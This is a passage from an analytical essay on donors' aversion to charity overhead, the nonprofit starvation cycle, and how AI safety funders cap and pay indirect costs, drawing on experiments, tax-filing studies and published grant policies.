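| Overhead covered | 8.55% | $27.04 | $23,120 |

The overhead letter raised 75% more than the seed letter, 89% more than the match letter and nearly three times as much as the control. It raised more than the seed and match letters only because more people donated, since its average gift was slightly smaller than theirs.

The comparison with the match letter is the best evidence that price does not fully explain donors' aversion to overhead. A matched dollar brings in a second dollar, so it buys more programme work than an overhead-free dollar unless overhead takes more than half of the money. Donors who cared only about price should usually have preferred the match, yet nearly twice as many people responded to the overhead letter. The result also fits poorly with the waste explanation, because the overhead letter mentioned $10,000 of overhead for a $20,000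 project, which could have alarmed anyone worried about waste.

Similarly, the foundation had $10,000 from the private donor and the same bills to pay whether it sent the seed letter or described the $10,000 as "overhead money". The overhead label changed which donor paid for the administration, but not how much it cost. Donors who respond to this label seem to care where their own dollars go.

There are other ways to read the results, though. Some recipients may have assumed that the private donor would give the $10,000 regardless, in which case the match gave them no extra reason to donate. The seed letter also implied that half of a $20,000 project was already funded, while the overhead letter left the full $20,000 to raise, so someone moved by unmet need had more reason to respond to the overhead letter. And because every letter that mentioned overhead also offered to cover it, the experiment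 cannot show how people would have reacted to a mention of overhead alone.

Charles, Sloan and Schubert (2020), in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, repeated the laboratory test online with people who were not students. Donations again fell as overhead rose. Telling people that someone else had paid for the overhead removed the aversion when the overhead ratio was 67%, as in the original, but not when it was 33%. None of the four explanations predicts that covering a large overhead works better than covering a moderate one, so I would put little weight on the exact pattern. Still, the mixed result suggests that the near-complete recovery among the Californian students was partly luck or particular to them.

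The charity in the laboratory experiment, charity: water, already works this way. Gifts from the public go entirely to programmes, while a separate group of wealthy donors, called The Well, pays the running costs. Gneezy and colleagues recommend the approach to other charities because persuading a handful of large donors is easier than changing the public's mind. They acknowledge that it may only draw money away from other charities. It could also make overhead even less popular, as more charities compete to promise that none of the public's money will pay for it.

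### When the costs say nothing about the charity

If donors dislike overhead only because they see it as a sign of waste, they should ignore costs that have nothing to do with how well a charity is run. Two studies tested this, one with fees on a donation website and the other with the costs of complying with regulations.

Schoolteachers used the website to request money for classroom projects, and the platform added its own costs. IZA World of Labor reports that donors were less likely to fund a project when these costs were high relative to the amount requested, even though the costs were explicitly unrelated to the project's quality. The price explanation predicts this, but donors who wanted all their money to reach the classroom would have behaved the same way.

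Samahita and Lades (2021) of University College Dublin tested whether donors would forgive costs that the law imposes, in *The Unintended Side Effects of Regulating Charities*. Their 1,032 participants matched the Irish population in age and gender. For each of a series of unnamed charities, participants saw a pie chart of how the charity spent donations and divided €10 between themselves and the charity. One participant in ten would have one of their decisions carried out.

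The charts separated compliance costs from other overhead. Participants read that compliance costs come from meeting government rules on transparency and accountability, and that an individual charity cannot influence these costs. The charity controlled other overhead, such as salaries, fundraising and venue hire.

A charity that spent 80% on programmes, 10% on compliance and 10% on other overhead received €6.89 on average. When other overhead rose to 30% at the expense of programmes, the average gift fell by 18.1% to €5.64. When compliance costs rose to 30% instead, the average gift fell by 15.1% to €5.85. The difference between these two lower averages is not statistically significant, but an analysis of several charities together does show a difference. Each extra percentage point spent on other overhead reduced the average gift by about 5.5 cents, compared with about 4.3 cents for compliance.

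On these estimates, people's reaction to overhead was almost four-fifths as strong as usual even when they had no reason to blame the charity. Suspicion of the charity's managers would then explain about a fifth of the usual reaction, provided participants believed what they read. Although 44% got at least one of three comprehension questions wrong, the findings were stronger when those people were excluded.

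Samahita and Lades also described a government subsidy that cut compliance costs from 30% to 10% and moved the savings into programmes. Average gifts rose from €5.85 to €6.92, almost exactly what the charity with 10% compliance costs had received without a subsidy. Participants apparently objected to giving up programme spending to pay for regulation, rather than to regulation itself.

In a second task, participants chose which of two charities should receive €100. One charity always spent 80% on programmes and gave no breakdown of the remaining 20%. About 70% of participants instead chose a charity that also spent 80% on programmes but reported that the rest was split evenly between compliance and other overhead. But only 21% to 22% chose a charity with a breakdown if it spent 60% on programmes.

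The experiment probably exaggerates how much cost shares matter in real life, because the participants knew nothing else about the charities, whereas a real donor may have read a charity's research or met its staff. Even so, the participants knew that compliance spending was meant to make charities more accountable, and they penalised it almost as heavily as venue hire. Of the experiments on overhead, this one comes closest to testing whether donors will pay for checks.

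### Suspicion among committed donors

A field experiment with the Protestant Church in Bavaria suggests the opposite, at least for some donors. Each year the church's local districts write to adult members asking for a contribution to a local fund, with a recommended amount of €5 to €100, depending on income. In 2016 the wider state church agreed to refund part of the districts' mailing costs, which let Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva describe the same kind of saving in different ways (*What drives overhead aversion in charity?*, 2023).

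The comparison letter said that a refund from the state church covered 30% of the cost of the mailing. The "efficiency" letter said that the district had cut the cost by 30%, and didn't mention the refund. Both letters reported the same saving, but the second made the district look better managed. The "impact" letter said that the refund covered the whole cost, so the member's full contribution would go to its purpose.

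Across all 6,433 members analysed, neither the efficiency letter nor the impact letter significantly changed the share who gave or the average amount. But the efficiency letter raised the share giving more than the suggested amount from 6.6% to about 9.3%. This effect came from strongly committed donors, the roughly 15% whom a statistical model expected to give at least the suggested amount anyway. They gave 21% more on average after the efficiency letter, while the impact letter did not affect their giving.

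The other members did not respond to the efficiency letter, and the impact letter reduced the share who gave from 9.1% to about 7.2%. Cagala and colleagues suggest this was crowding out, because members who learned that the state church was paying may have felt less need to give.

The Bavarian impact letter was a weak test, so its result is only weak evidence against the American mailing, where covering overhead greatly increased giving. Each letter cost €0.72 to send, so covering all of the cost instead of 30% freed only about 50 cents. Strongly committed donors in the comparison group gave almost €26 on average, so even someone who cared a great deal where her money went might not have noticed the difference.

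The efficiency letter concerned even less money, about 22 cents, yet committed donors gave several euros more. The saving was too small to justify that response, so the donors presumably took the letter as evidence of how the district managed its money in general. Cagala and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how members understood the letters, and some may have thought the saving was permanent.

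The two mailings also reached people with different ties to the organisation. Church members may give for decades and have good reason to care whether the church is well run, while the American recipients were answering a single letter from a foundation. Cagala and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the students in the laboratory, who made a one-time decision. If such ties matter, regular supporters of an AI safety organisation may worry about its competence, while occasional donors on a crowdfunding site may mainly want to pay for the project.

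### What is easy to compare

Caviola and colleagues tested whether donors rely on overhead because they cannot judge results. They told 94 Americans how much a charity spent on administration out of every $1,000 donated, and how many lives it saved with the rest. Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives. Charity B spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many.

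People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 if it was A and $254 if it was B. People who saw both said they would give $310 to A and $102 to B. Seeing both let them judge whether five lives was a good result, and they favoured the charity that saved more. The gifts were hypothetical, but Spiteri (2022) repeated the study in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* and found the same pattern.

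In a second study, 201 people considered four charities. Three saved five lives per $1,000 and had overheads of 5%, 30% and 90%. The fourth saved two lives per $1,000 and had an overhead of 5%. The table gives the average hypothetical gifts.

| Charity | Gift when seen alone | Gift when seen beside the two-life charity | Gift to the two-life charity in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lives, 5% overhead | $284 | $358 | $60 |
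| Five lives, 30% overhead | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| Five lives, 90% overhead | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| Two lives, 5% overhead | $316 | – | – |

When people saw one charity at a time, they largely ignored how many lives it saved. In the side-by-side comparisons, they gave more to the charity that saved five lives, but its lead shrank as its overhead rose. At 90% overhead, the lead was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

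The shrinking lead is hard to explain by price or waste, because the number of lives saved per $1,000 donated already takes overhead into account. The charity with 90% overhead helped as many people as the one with 5%. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some donors value low overhead for its own sake, perhaps because a gift feels purer if most of it reaches people in need. This motive is close to wanting one's own money to reach the beneficiary.

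Comparing charities side by side only helps if they report results in the same unit. AI safety has no equivalent of lives saved per $1,000. A grantmaker comparing a group that studies deception in AI models with one that trains policy staff has no common measure of what they achieve. She can still compare their overhead ratios, because both are percentages.

Donors may also have a rough idea of how much overhead is acceptable. *How High Is Too High?* describes an experiment in which people saw a nonprofit with overhead of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. Gifts to human service organisations fell substantially once overhead reached 35%. If price were the only explanation, we would expect giving to decline more steadily, because the price is already 19% higher at 20% overhead than at 5%.

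The way a charity presents its overhead can also affect whether donors choose to fund it. In *Overhead As Investment*, Geiser and Lewis (2021) compared the usual overhead percentage with a statement of how much money the overhead had helped to raise, such as "we've raised $1 for every $0.30 spent". People rated the charity as more efficient when they saw the second description. In two further studies with 1,152 people, participants chose whether a real donation should pay for overhead or programmes, and more of them chose overhead when it was described this way.

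One of those studies recruited members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has many supporters in AI safety. The wording affected them too, though one might expect them to look past the ratio. But the new description works by linking overhead to fundraising, so it would help less when an organisation is trying to pay for a finance team that raises no money.

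### How general the effect is

A meta-analysis by Hung, Lu and Hung pooled 386 estimates from 52 studies and found that, on average, donations are lower where the price of giving is higher. The studies disagreed considerably, and some found that donations rose with the price. The average also doesn't show why donors react, because a higher price usually means higher overhead, which is consistent with all four explanations.

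The strength of the relationship depended on the years the data covered and on whether the donors were individuals or institutions such as foundations and businesses. Hung, Hager and Tian (2023) ran a separate meta-analysis of overhead aversion, *Do donors penalize nonprofits with higher non-program costs?*, and also stress that donors differ because some are more willing than others to spend time learning how a nonprofit operates. Experiments on students and online volunteers are therefore an unreliable guide to the few large funders who dominate AI safety.

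Large funders may care about overhead at least as much as small donors do. Hung, Lu and Hung cite earlier research showing that most American donors do not use charity ratings, but that those who give large sums use them more. Large donors have more reason to look up the numbers and more opportunity to act on them.

### The case for caring about overhead

It is reasonable for donors to consider overhead, because they usually cannot observe how good a charity's work is, and the overhead ratio is easy to find. If two charities do the same work at the same programme cost, the one with the lower ratio helps more people for the same donation. A very high ratio may also be a warning sign. Irish charities have had scandals over undeclared conflicts of interest and excessive pay for chief executives, and a donor who avoided charities with high overheads might not have given to some of those involved.

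The committed donors in Bavaria behaved as this defence suggests, giving more when they had reason to think their district was well managed. In an experiment reported in *Breaking the nonprofit starvation cycle?* (Tian, Hung and Frumkin, 2020), people also gave significantly more to charities with high overhead when those charities also provided information about their performance and transparency. These donors seem to have used overhead as a substitute for information they lacked, and were willing to reconsider when they got it.

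But this defence does not cover everything donors do. People avoided platform fees and compliance costs even though those costs were not evidence of bad management. And when Caviola and colleagues told people exactly how many lives a charity saved, high overhead still put them off. Using the overhead ratio to find good charities is also a problem because it does not correlate with cost-effectiveness.

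The ratio is limited as protection against fraud because charities calculate it themselves. Gneezy and colleagues note that donor pressure leads charities to under-report their overhead. A dishonest manager has even more reason to do so, and a suspiciously low ratio attracts praise rather than questions. I have not seen data showing that charities with high reported overhead are more likely to be fraudulent, so this part of the defence rests mostly on scandals and common sense.

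The overhead ratio is easiest to defend as a rough filter for someone who is giving $50 and has ten minutes to decide. A professional grantmaker learns very little from it once she has read the accounts and compared the spending with what the organisation produced.

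## What low overhead does to organisations

A charity whose donors dislike overhead can spend less on administration or report less than it spends. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Gregory and Howard (2009) argue that both responses make the problem worse, through a loop they call the *starvation cycle*. Funders expect an unrealistically low overhead ratio, and managers feel pressure to meet it, so they cut administration and under-report what remains. Funders then see low figures and come to expect even lower ones.

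Gregory and Howard drew on their work at Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits. They studied four American youth charities, interviewed managers and funders, and relied heavily on the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, which the Urban Institute and Indiana University ran in the early 2000s. The project's researchers analysed more than 250,000 tax forms, surveyed about 1,500 nonprofits and studied nine in depth.

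### From expectations to accounts

The first step, low expectations for overhead, is well documented. In a 2001 survey that Gregory and Howard cite, more than half of American adults thought overhead should be 20% of spending or less. The four charities' government contracts allowed them to spend at most 15% of the money on indirect costs, and foundations allowed an average of 10% to 15% of each grant.

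Many funders know these allowances are too low. In a survey of 820 American foundations, only 20% said their grants included enough overhead to cover the time grantees spent reporting to them. One Bridgespan client spent about 31% of the value of a government grant administering it, although the funder allowed only 13%.

The project's survey also found pressure on managers, which 36% of nonprofits felt from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations. Foundations may not see themselves as a source of this pressure. *Paying for Overhead*, by the Center on Philanthropy at Indiana University, found that 69% of foundations said they were willing to fund every type of overhead, yet 64.5% had no history of funding administrative costs. If both figures describe the same foundations, at least a third said they were willing to fund administrative costs but had no history of doing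 so.

Suppose again that an organisation spends $1 million a year, $200,000 of it on overhead. Restricted grants pay for everything it does, and no funder lets overhead exceed 15% of a grant. Grants that cover its $800,000 of direct costs can then total at most $941,000 ($800,000 ÷ 0.85), which leaves it $59,000 short. It could dismiss its bookkeeper and cut its spending to $941,000. Or it could reclassify $50,000 of an administrator's pay as a programme cost, which would raise its direct costs on paper to $850,000 and let the grants cover the full $1 million. Either way the organisation reports 15% overhead, and a funder who reads only the accounts cannot tell which it did.

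Researchers have observed both responses, but the last step of the cycle is mostly inferred. Some evidence suggests that managers copy one another. One of the nine organisations planned to change how it allocated costs because similar agencies reported lower overhead. The finance chief of one youth charity found a peer that charged 70% of its finance director's time to programmes. But neither Gregory and Howard nor the Overhead Cost Project followed the same funders over several years to see whether their expectations fell.

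### What organisations go without

*Getting What We Pay For* (2004), one of the project's briefs, compares the three of the nine organisations that had the weakest administration with the three that had the strongest.

| Organisation | Annual cash spending | Share of funding that is restricted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy agency | $400,000 | 50% | Inexperienced administrative director, poor student database |
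| Food bank | $500,000 | 60% | Administrative director three days a week, leaking roof |
| Domestic abuse agency | $1m | 50% | Low salaries, no tracking of clients |
| Advocacy organisation | $2.2m | 0% | Two finance staff, a year's expenses in reserve |
| Health foundation | $5m | 0% | Three finance staff, recently renovated offices |
| Christian school | $9m | 0% | Chief operating officer and seven accounting staff |

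The organisations with weak administration were both small and dependent on restricted money, so the table alone does not show how much each factor contributed. Another organisation, which spent $40m a year, 80% of it from restricted public money, also had inadequate administration, which suggests that being large is not enough to prevent the problem. But these are very few cases, and a food bank differs from a school in many ways besides the terms of its grants.

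The effects on daily work are easier to believe because the researchers saw some of them. At one site, the chief executive swept out rainwater during the interview. Managers found missing invoices and bookkeeping errors where nobody was trained in finance. Agencies without a decent database could not give funders basic information about their results.

That last problem may help sustain the cycle, because donors without information on results rely on the overhead ratio, which makes it harder for organisations to pay for a database. A foundation manager told Gregory and Howard that organisations need flexible money to track their results, but funders want to see results before giving it. At one network of youth programmes, staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand.

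### How organisations report their costs

Most American research on overhead uses Form 990, the public tax return on which nonprofits divide their spending between programmes, management and fundraising. Salaries are usually the largest cost, so the overhead ratio depends heavily on how an organisation classifies its employees' time. If an organisation that spends $1 million a year reclassifies half of its director's $150,000 salary from management to programmes, its reported overhead falls by 7.5 percentage points, although her work has not changed.

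Few organisations have good records on which to base their overhead figures. Wing, Pollak and colleagues report in *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (2006) that barely a third of the organisations surveyed tracked staff time by category in each pay period. At most of the nine case-study organisations, one or two people decided once a year how everyone had spent their time.

Some of the reported figures are hard to believe. Wing and colleagues found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs, as did nearly a fifth of those that raised more than $5m. In one case study, the audit team had recorded more than $500,000 of fundraising expenses, but a tax specialist at the same firm entered zero on the Form 990, and nobody at the organisation had noticed almost a year later.

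Overhead figures can also mislead because many larger nonprofits consist of several legal entities that file separately. In three of the five larger cases with this structure, one entity reported all or almost all of the overhead, which made the others' overhead look extremely low. The tax form can also make overhead look too high, because it leaves out donated space and services. *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (2004), another of the project's briefs, describes an organisation that lost a grant because its overhead exceeded 30% of its spending, although the figure fell to 12% when these donations were included.

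Misreporting is not always dishonest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* says that charities sometimes hid fundraising costs deliberately, but just as often lacked the means to track them accurately. But in the nine case studies, virtually all the errors in dividing costs between programmes and overhead made overhead look lower, whereas random mistakes would go in both directions. The project's researchers blame pressure from funders. Laziness could also contribute, since the simplest option is to charge someone's whole salary to a programme.

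Gregory and Howard found that their four youth charities reported overhead of 13% to 22% when the true range was 17% to 35%. Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa, in a 2024 paper also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, estimated this gap for nonprofit managers more generally. Managers gave only the sum of their answers to several questions, so nobody had to reveal an individual answer. The researchers compared the sums from different groups to estimate the average answer to the sensitive question. The results suggest that managers may understate overhead by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 16.

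### Whether overhead has fallen

If the starvation cycle is widespread, reported overhead should fall over time. Lecy and Searing tested this in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2014), using 288,160 American tax filings from 1985 to 2007. The average reported overhead ratio fell from 20.9% to 18.3%, a difference of $26,000 a year for a $1 million organisation. The fall remained after they adjusted for organisations' size and field of work.

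The main sample contained too many large organisations, so Lecy and Searing also used a dataset of every nonprofit that filed the forms. They compared groups of similar size in 1998 and 2003, and again found lower overhead ratios in 2003 among organisations with revenues above $100,000. In the main sample, however, the adjusted average was lowest in 2003 and slightly higher by 2007, whereas a self-reinforcing cycle should have kept lowering it.

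Administration fell from 19.1% to 15.3% of spending, while fundraising rose from 1.8% to 3%. Donor pressure alone doesn't easily explain the rise in fundraising, because some of the case-study organisations thought donors minded fundraising costs even more than administration. Lecy and Searing point out that fiercer competition for donations would lead charities to spend more on fundraising. Or some charities may have stopped making the implausible claim that they spent nothing on it.

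Lecy and Searing assume that the decline reflects both real cuts and changes in reporting, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed. This is a serious limitation because, if managers understate overhead by 10 points, as Kim and colleagues estimate, a modest increase in understatement could account for the whole 2.6-point fall.

Reported overhead ratios also fell in Germany. Another paper called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Schubert and Boenigk, 2019) found a significant decline between 2006 and 2015 among nonprofits without government funding, even though American nonprofits had named government agencies as their most common source of pressure. The German decline came from cuts in fundraising, which had grown in the American data, so the same mechanism may not explain the trend in both countries.

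### Whether more overhead improves results

A falling overhead ratio does no harm if administration has become cheaper. Computers took over a lot of clerical work between 1985 and 2007, and an office that needs fewer clerks is not necessarily underfunded. To show harm, researchers have to connect overhead to what organisations achieve.

Until recently there was little research of this kind. In a 2019 conference paper, Altamimi and Liu described the evidence that low overhead damages programmes as "largely anecdotal". Their full study (2022) used data on American arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. It found that programme outcomes improved as the overhead ratio rose to an optimal level, then got worse as it rose further.

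The curve may exaggerate the harm from high overhead, because poor results can raise the ratio. If a theatre cancels half its season, its programme spending falls but it still pays rent, so its overhead ratio rises. The optimum also describes arts organisations on average, so it would be a poor target for a particular research group.

Overhead ratios also vary with an organisation's size. Lecy and Searing found that very small nonprofits, which often depend on volunteers, report little overhead. In the 2003 data, the median ratio was 8% at around $100,000 of revenue, peaked at 12.6% at around $550,000, then fell in larger organisations. A growing organisation should therefore expect its ratio to rise when it hires its first administrators. Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, has recommended a ceiling of 25%, while *Getting What We Pay For* suggests that watchdogs also consider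 a floor. A ceiling or a floor would have to vary with an organisation's size and type of work.

Very low spending on administration appears risky. Lecy and Searing cite research in which organisations in the lowest fifth for administrative costs were more vulnerable to financial shocks. But high overhead sometimes reflects the misuse of money that donors fear. The Cancer Fund of America spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's relatives as on its programmes.

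### Paying the full cost

One remedy is to persuade donors to worry less about overhead. In 2013 GuideStar, a publisher of data on nonprofits, took part in the "Overhead Myth" campaign, urging donors to ask what good results cost instead of how little overhead a charity could survive on. The campaign's effect is difficult to isolate, but Kim and colleagues described a persistent preference for low overhead in 2024.

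Bridgespan's *Improving Indirect Cost Recovery* says that most funders cap indirect costs at a flat rate of 10% to 20% of direct costs, which is too little even for an organisation with an overhead ratio of 20%. In 2016 Bridgespan analysed 20 high-performing nonprofits and found that the usual caps were too low for most of them. Their costs also varied with the kind of work they did, so a higher flat rate would still pay some too little and others too much. *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016) therefore proposed that funders pay each grantee's real costs.

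Paying grantees' actual overheads in full gives them less to gain from disguising administrators as programme staff. It also gives them less reason to economise, and funders have to examine the accounts more closely because the accounts determine what they pay. A fixed budget also covers less project work when the overhead rate is higher. With $10m, a funder can pay for $9.1m of direct costs at a rate of 10%, but only $8m at 25%. The extra $1.1m of projects is partly an illusion if grantees must raise the missing overhead elsewhere or neglect their administration, but a funder that pays in full will still have fewer projects to announce.

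The Bridgespan analysis shows what successful nonprofits spend on overhead, but not whether paying weaker organisations the same rate would make them successful. Twelve private foundations nevertheless worked together from 2019 to 2021 on better ways to cover indirect costs in project grants, according to Humentum (2022).

General support avoids the need to set an overhead rate. Gregory and Howard cite a 2006 study of nearly 2,000 nonprofit executives in which general support played a major role in reducing burnout and stress. Executives' wellbeing is only indirect evidence about their programmes, though, and funders may give general support to organisations that are already well run. In one survey that Gregory and Howard report, 80% of foundations made some general support grants, but the median foundation gave only 20% of its grant money this way.

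Gregory and Howard want funders to act first because a nonprofit that reports its true overhead may lose money to competitors that do not. They call for a coordinated effort, since most charities depend on many funders with different rules. AI safety is unusual because so much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, which could therefore remove much of the pressure on its grantees without waiting for other funders to agree.

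## How AI safety funders pay for overhead

Coefficient Giving's only published overhead rule, its *Policy on Indirect Costs*, limits overhead for universities and community colleges to 10% of a grant's direct costs. The policy sets no rate for other recipients, so nonprofits presumably settle their overhead with a grantmaker when they agree a budget.

The organisation already had this 10% limit when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* from that time used the same sample calculation, in which a $110 grant may include $10 of overhead but a $100 grant may not, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. The current version is slightly stricter because it also bars universities from charging overhead on money they pass to subgrantees or subcontractors.

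### The written limits

Schmidt Sciences applies its limit more widely. Its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered awards that could reach $5m or more, and required all applicants, including nonprofits, to keep indirect costs at or below 10%. Schmidt also ran a joint call with Google DeepMind and three other partners on the safety of systems with many AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* states that the 10% limit in this call covers only projects that Schmidt funds, so the overhead an applicant can charge could depend on which partner picks the proposal.

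Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, makes much smaller grants. Its 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, allows overhead of up to 10% of direct research costs "where these directly support the funded work". This condition is odd, because overhead is by definition spending that does not belong to one project. A $50,000 award can include only about $4,500 of overhead, and Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) required grantees to write two progress reports a year.

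Two smaller funders have similar rules. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) allows 10% of direct costs for overhead. Astera Institute's *Our Indirect Costs Policy* allows no overhead unless the award agreement includes it, and then at most 10% of the total award.

| Funder | Limit on overhead | Recipients covered | Most overhead in a $1m award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% of direct costs, none on subgrants | Universities and community colleges | $90,909 |
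| Schmidt Sciences (joint call) | 10% of the award | All | $100,000 |
| Foresight Institute | 10% of direct research costs | All | $90,909 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 10% of direct costs | All | $90,909 |
| Astera Institute | None by default, otherwise 10% of the award | All | $0 or $100,000 |

### Why funders set a limit

None of these funders explains its limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it aims to cover all of a project's costs, but then limits overhead to 10%.

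For universities, the most likely reason is bargaining. Harvard (2013) tells its staff to check whether a foundation has a public overhead policy, and to recover as much overhead as school policy, the foundation's published rate or direct negotiation allows. If a foundation publishes a 10% limit, the researcher can show it to the university. Without a published limit, the foundation may have to negotiate each grant with an institution whose full rate is several times higher. This would also explain why Coefficient's policy names only universities and community colleges, since a small nonprofit rarely has a standard rate to impose on funders.

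The limit lets the funder pay for much more research with the same money. If a university charged overhead at 60% of direct costs, a $1m award would pay for $625,000 of research. At 10%, it would pay for $909,091, or 45% more, though the gain is smaller if the researchers have to cover the missing overhead themselves.

Custom probably influences overhead rates too. Carnegie Mellon's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists maximum overhead rates of 10% for American universities at the Gates Foundation, 20% at the Ford Foundation and zero at several others. AI safety funders are therefore within the normal range for American philanthropy, and a new funder could easily copy 10% without calculating what its grantees need.

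Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, has a *Policy on indirect costs* that distinguishes grants for a particular project, where it limits indirect costs to 10%, from grants that fund an organisation's entire operations. The distinction makes sense for other funders too, because a grant for the whole organisation already covers overhead such as bookkeeping.

### What universities and nonprofits lose

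For example, a university whose full indirect cost rate is 60% of direct costs might receive a $1m award that limits overhead to 10%. If the limit is 10% of direct costs, the award pays for $909,091 of research and $90,909 of overhead. Full overhead on that research would be $545,455, so the university is short by about $455,000. If the limit is 10% of the total award, the award pays for $900,000 of research and $100,000 of overhead. Full overhead would then be $540,000, so the university is short by $440,000.

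Real gaps are often smaller, because universities apply their rates to a modified base that leaves out some direct costs. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) uses a base of this kind and counts only the first $25,000 of each subgrant. Suppose the university in the example uses the same base and passes $325,000 of its Coefficient award to a partner. Coefficient allows no overhead on the subgrant, so the university can charge only about $61,000. Its full rate on the modified base would be about $383,000, so the gap falls to about $322,000. (The partner has overhead of its own to cover.)

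When a grant or gift doesn't cover a university's full overhead, someone inside the university, such as the lead researcher or the department, has to find the rest. Harvard's *Indirect Costs* gives a full rate of 68.5% on a modified base for organised research. If a company's published limit is lower, the lead researcher must make up the shortfall by the same methods Harvard prescribes for foundation grants. Under Brandeis' *Gift Overhead Assessment*, the department pays when a donor refuses or reduces the administrative charge on a gift.

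Universities' supporters also object that overhead limits hurt poorer institutions most. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a brief from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, argues that smaller colleges lack the endowments and donor networks that help large universities absorb unpaid costs. The brief is about federal grants, but the argument also applies to philanthropy. A 10% limit could steer AI safety grants towards rich universities even if no grantmaker wants that.

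However, the $455,000 gap probably exaggerates what it costs a university to host one more project. The full rate is an average over everything the university does, and two extra researchers in a computer science department do not require another library or payroll office. The case for paying the full rate becomes stronger as a research group grows, because eventually the group needs more space and administrators.

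Federal grants pay much more overhead. In the notice that began its attempt to limit overhead, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) reports about $26bn of direct costs and $9bn of overhead in fiscal 2023, an average overhead rate of roughly 35% of direct costs. Four federal agencies moved to cap their rates at 15% in 2025, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that legal action kept the caps from taking effect, and Congress protected the existing system in several funding laws for fiscal 2026. The administration was still proposing 15% for the NIH in April 2026, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that the stopgap law now funding the government expires on 11 December. If federal rates fell to 15%, universities would find it harder to accept 10% from foundations.

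A nonprofit usually has less other money to cover a shortfall. The organisation in the earlier example has $800,000 of direct costs and $200,000 of overhead. If all its grants add 10% of direct costs for overhead, it receives $80,000 and is $120,000 short.

The organisation can reduce the gap by charging more of its costs directly. The rules of the joint call allow applicants to budget for "allocated" staff salaries, so it could plausibly charge the project for the time an operations manager spends on it. That is legitimate if she keeps honest time records.

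Some funders provide shared resources themselves. Foresight Institute offers grantees office space in San Francisco and Berlin and the use of its computing clusters. Schmidt Sciences offers computing time, help from software engineers and credits for using commercial AI models. Foresight's office space saves a grantee rent that the 10% would not have covered, but it doesn't help groups in other cities or meet other needs such as accounting.

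### Grants for whole organisations

The funders that limit nonprofits' overhead give much less than Coefficient. Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give about $20m to AI safety in 2026, and Foresight gives a total of $4.5m to $5.5m a year, according to its 2025 guidelines. Coefficient's $160m grant to Resolution is several times their combined total. Coefficient does limit overhead on its university grants, but the largest grants it has announced went to independent organisations on quite different terms.

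BlueDot Impact's grant is the clearest case of unrestricted money, since Good Ventures records all $25.6m of it as general support. According to Manifund, BlueDot has since grown from 6 to 20 people in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year, and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. It has raised $71m in total, so Coefficient's grant is not paying for all of this growth.

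Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers recommended more than $70m over two years to help Redwood Research scale up its work. That suggests support for the organisation as a whole, but Coefficient does not say whether Redwood may spend the money as it likes.

Resolution says its grant has a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, so almost a third of the money is not guaranteed. The grant covers more than research. Resolution is recruiting operations staff and pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities. It will also give away a small part of the base, including some to shared infrastructure that it depends on. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so a 10% limit on overhead would have left Resolution with no other funder to cover the rest.

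Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to budget more for computing and competitive salaries. This is evidence that it doesn't want them to be frugal, but weaker evidence that it is willing to fund overhead. Computing and researchers' pay are direct costs, and a funder could be generous with those while being reluctant to pay for administrative staff such as accountants.

Smaller grants are better evidence here. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 to the research group Timaeus for "Operating Expenses", and $461,069 to Training for Good for operating costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy. The funder was evidently willing to name operating expenses in the title of a grant.

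Foundations outside the field sometimes do the same on a smaller scale. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $150,000 of "core support" in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The grant names one programme, so it may be less flexible than "core support" suggests.

General support can also pay for overhead that other funders don't cover. If the organisation that was $120,000 short wins a general support grant from Coefficient, it can use that money for the rent and bookkeeping behind projects that Schmidt or Foresight fund. Those funders then pay less than the full cost of their research, and Coefficient covers part of the difference.

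### Grantmakers as an overhead

From a donor's point of view, a grantmaker's salary is also overhead, because it pays for judgement about research rather than for research. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time and has responded partly by using less of it on each grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10m for an institute he is setting up.

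Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, including a share of its operations and communications staff. It has $1bn to give in 2026, or about $13m per person. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the team would cost $22.5m a year, a little over 2% of the grants. Doubling the team would then be worthwhile if it made the grants about 2% more valuable.

On those numbers, hiring more grantmakers looks worth the money. Coefficient says it has been hiring aggressively, so the shortage is probably not due to unwillingness to pay. Suitable people may be scarce, and training them takes the time of grantmakers who are already busy. However, Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October, though the page still invited people to express interest.

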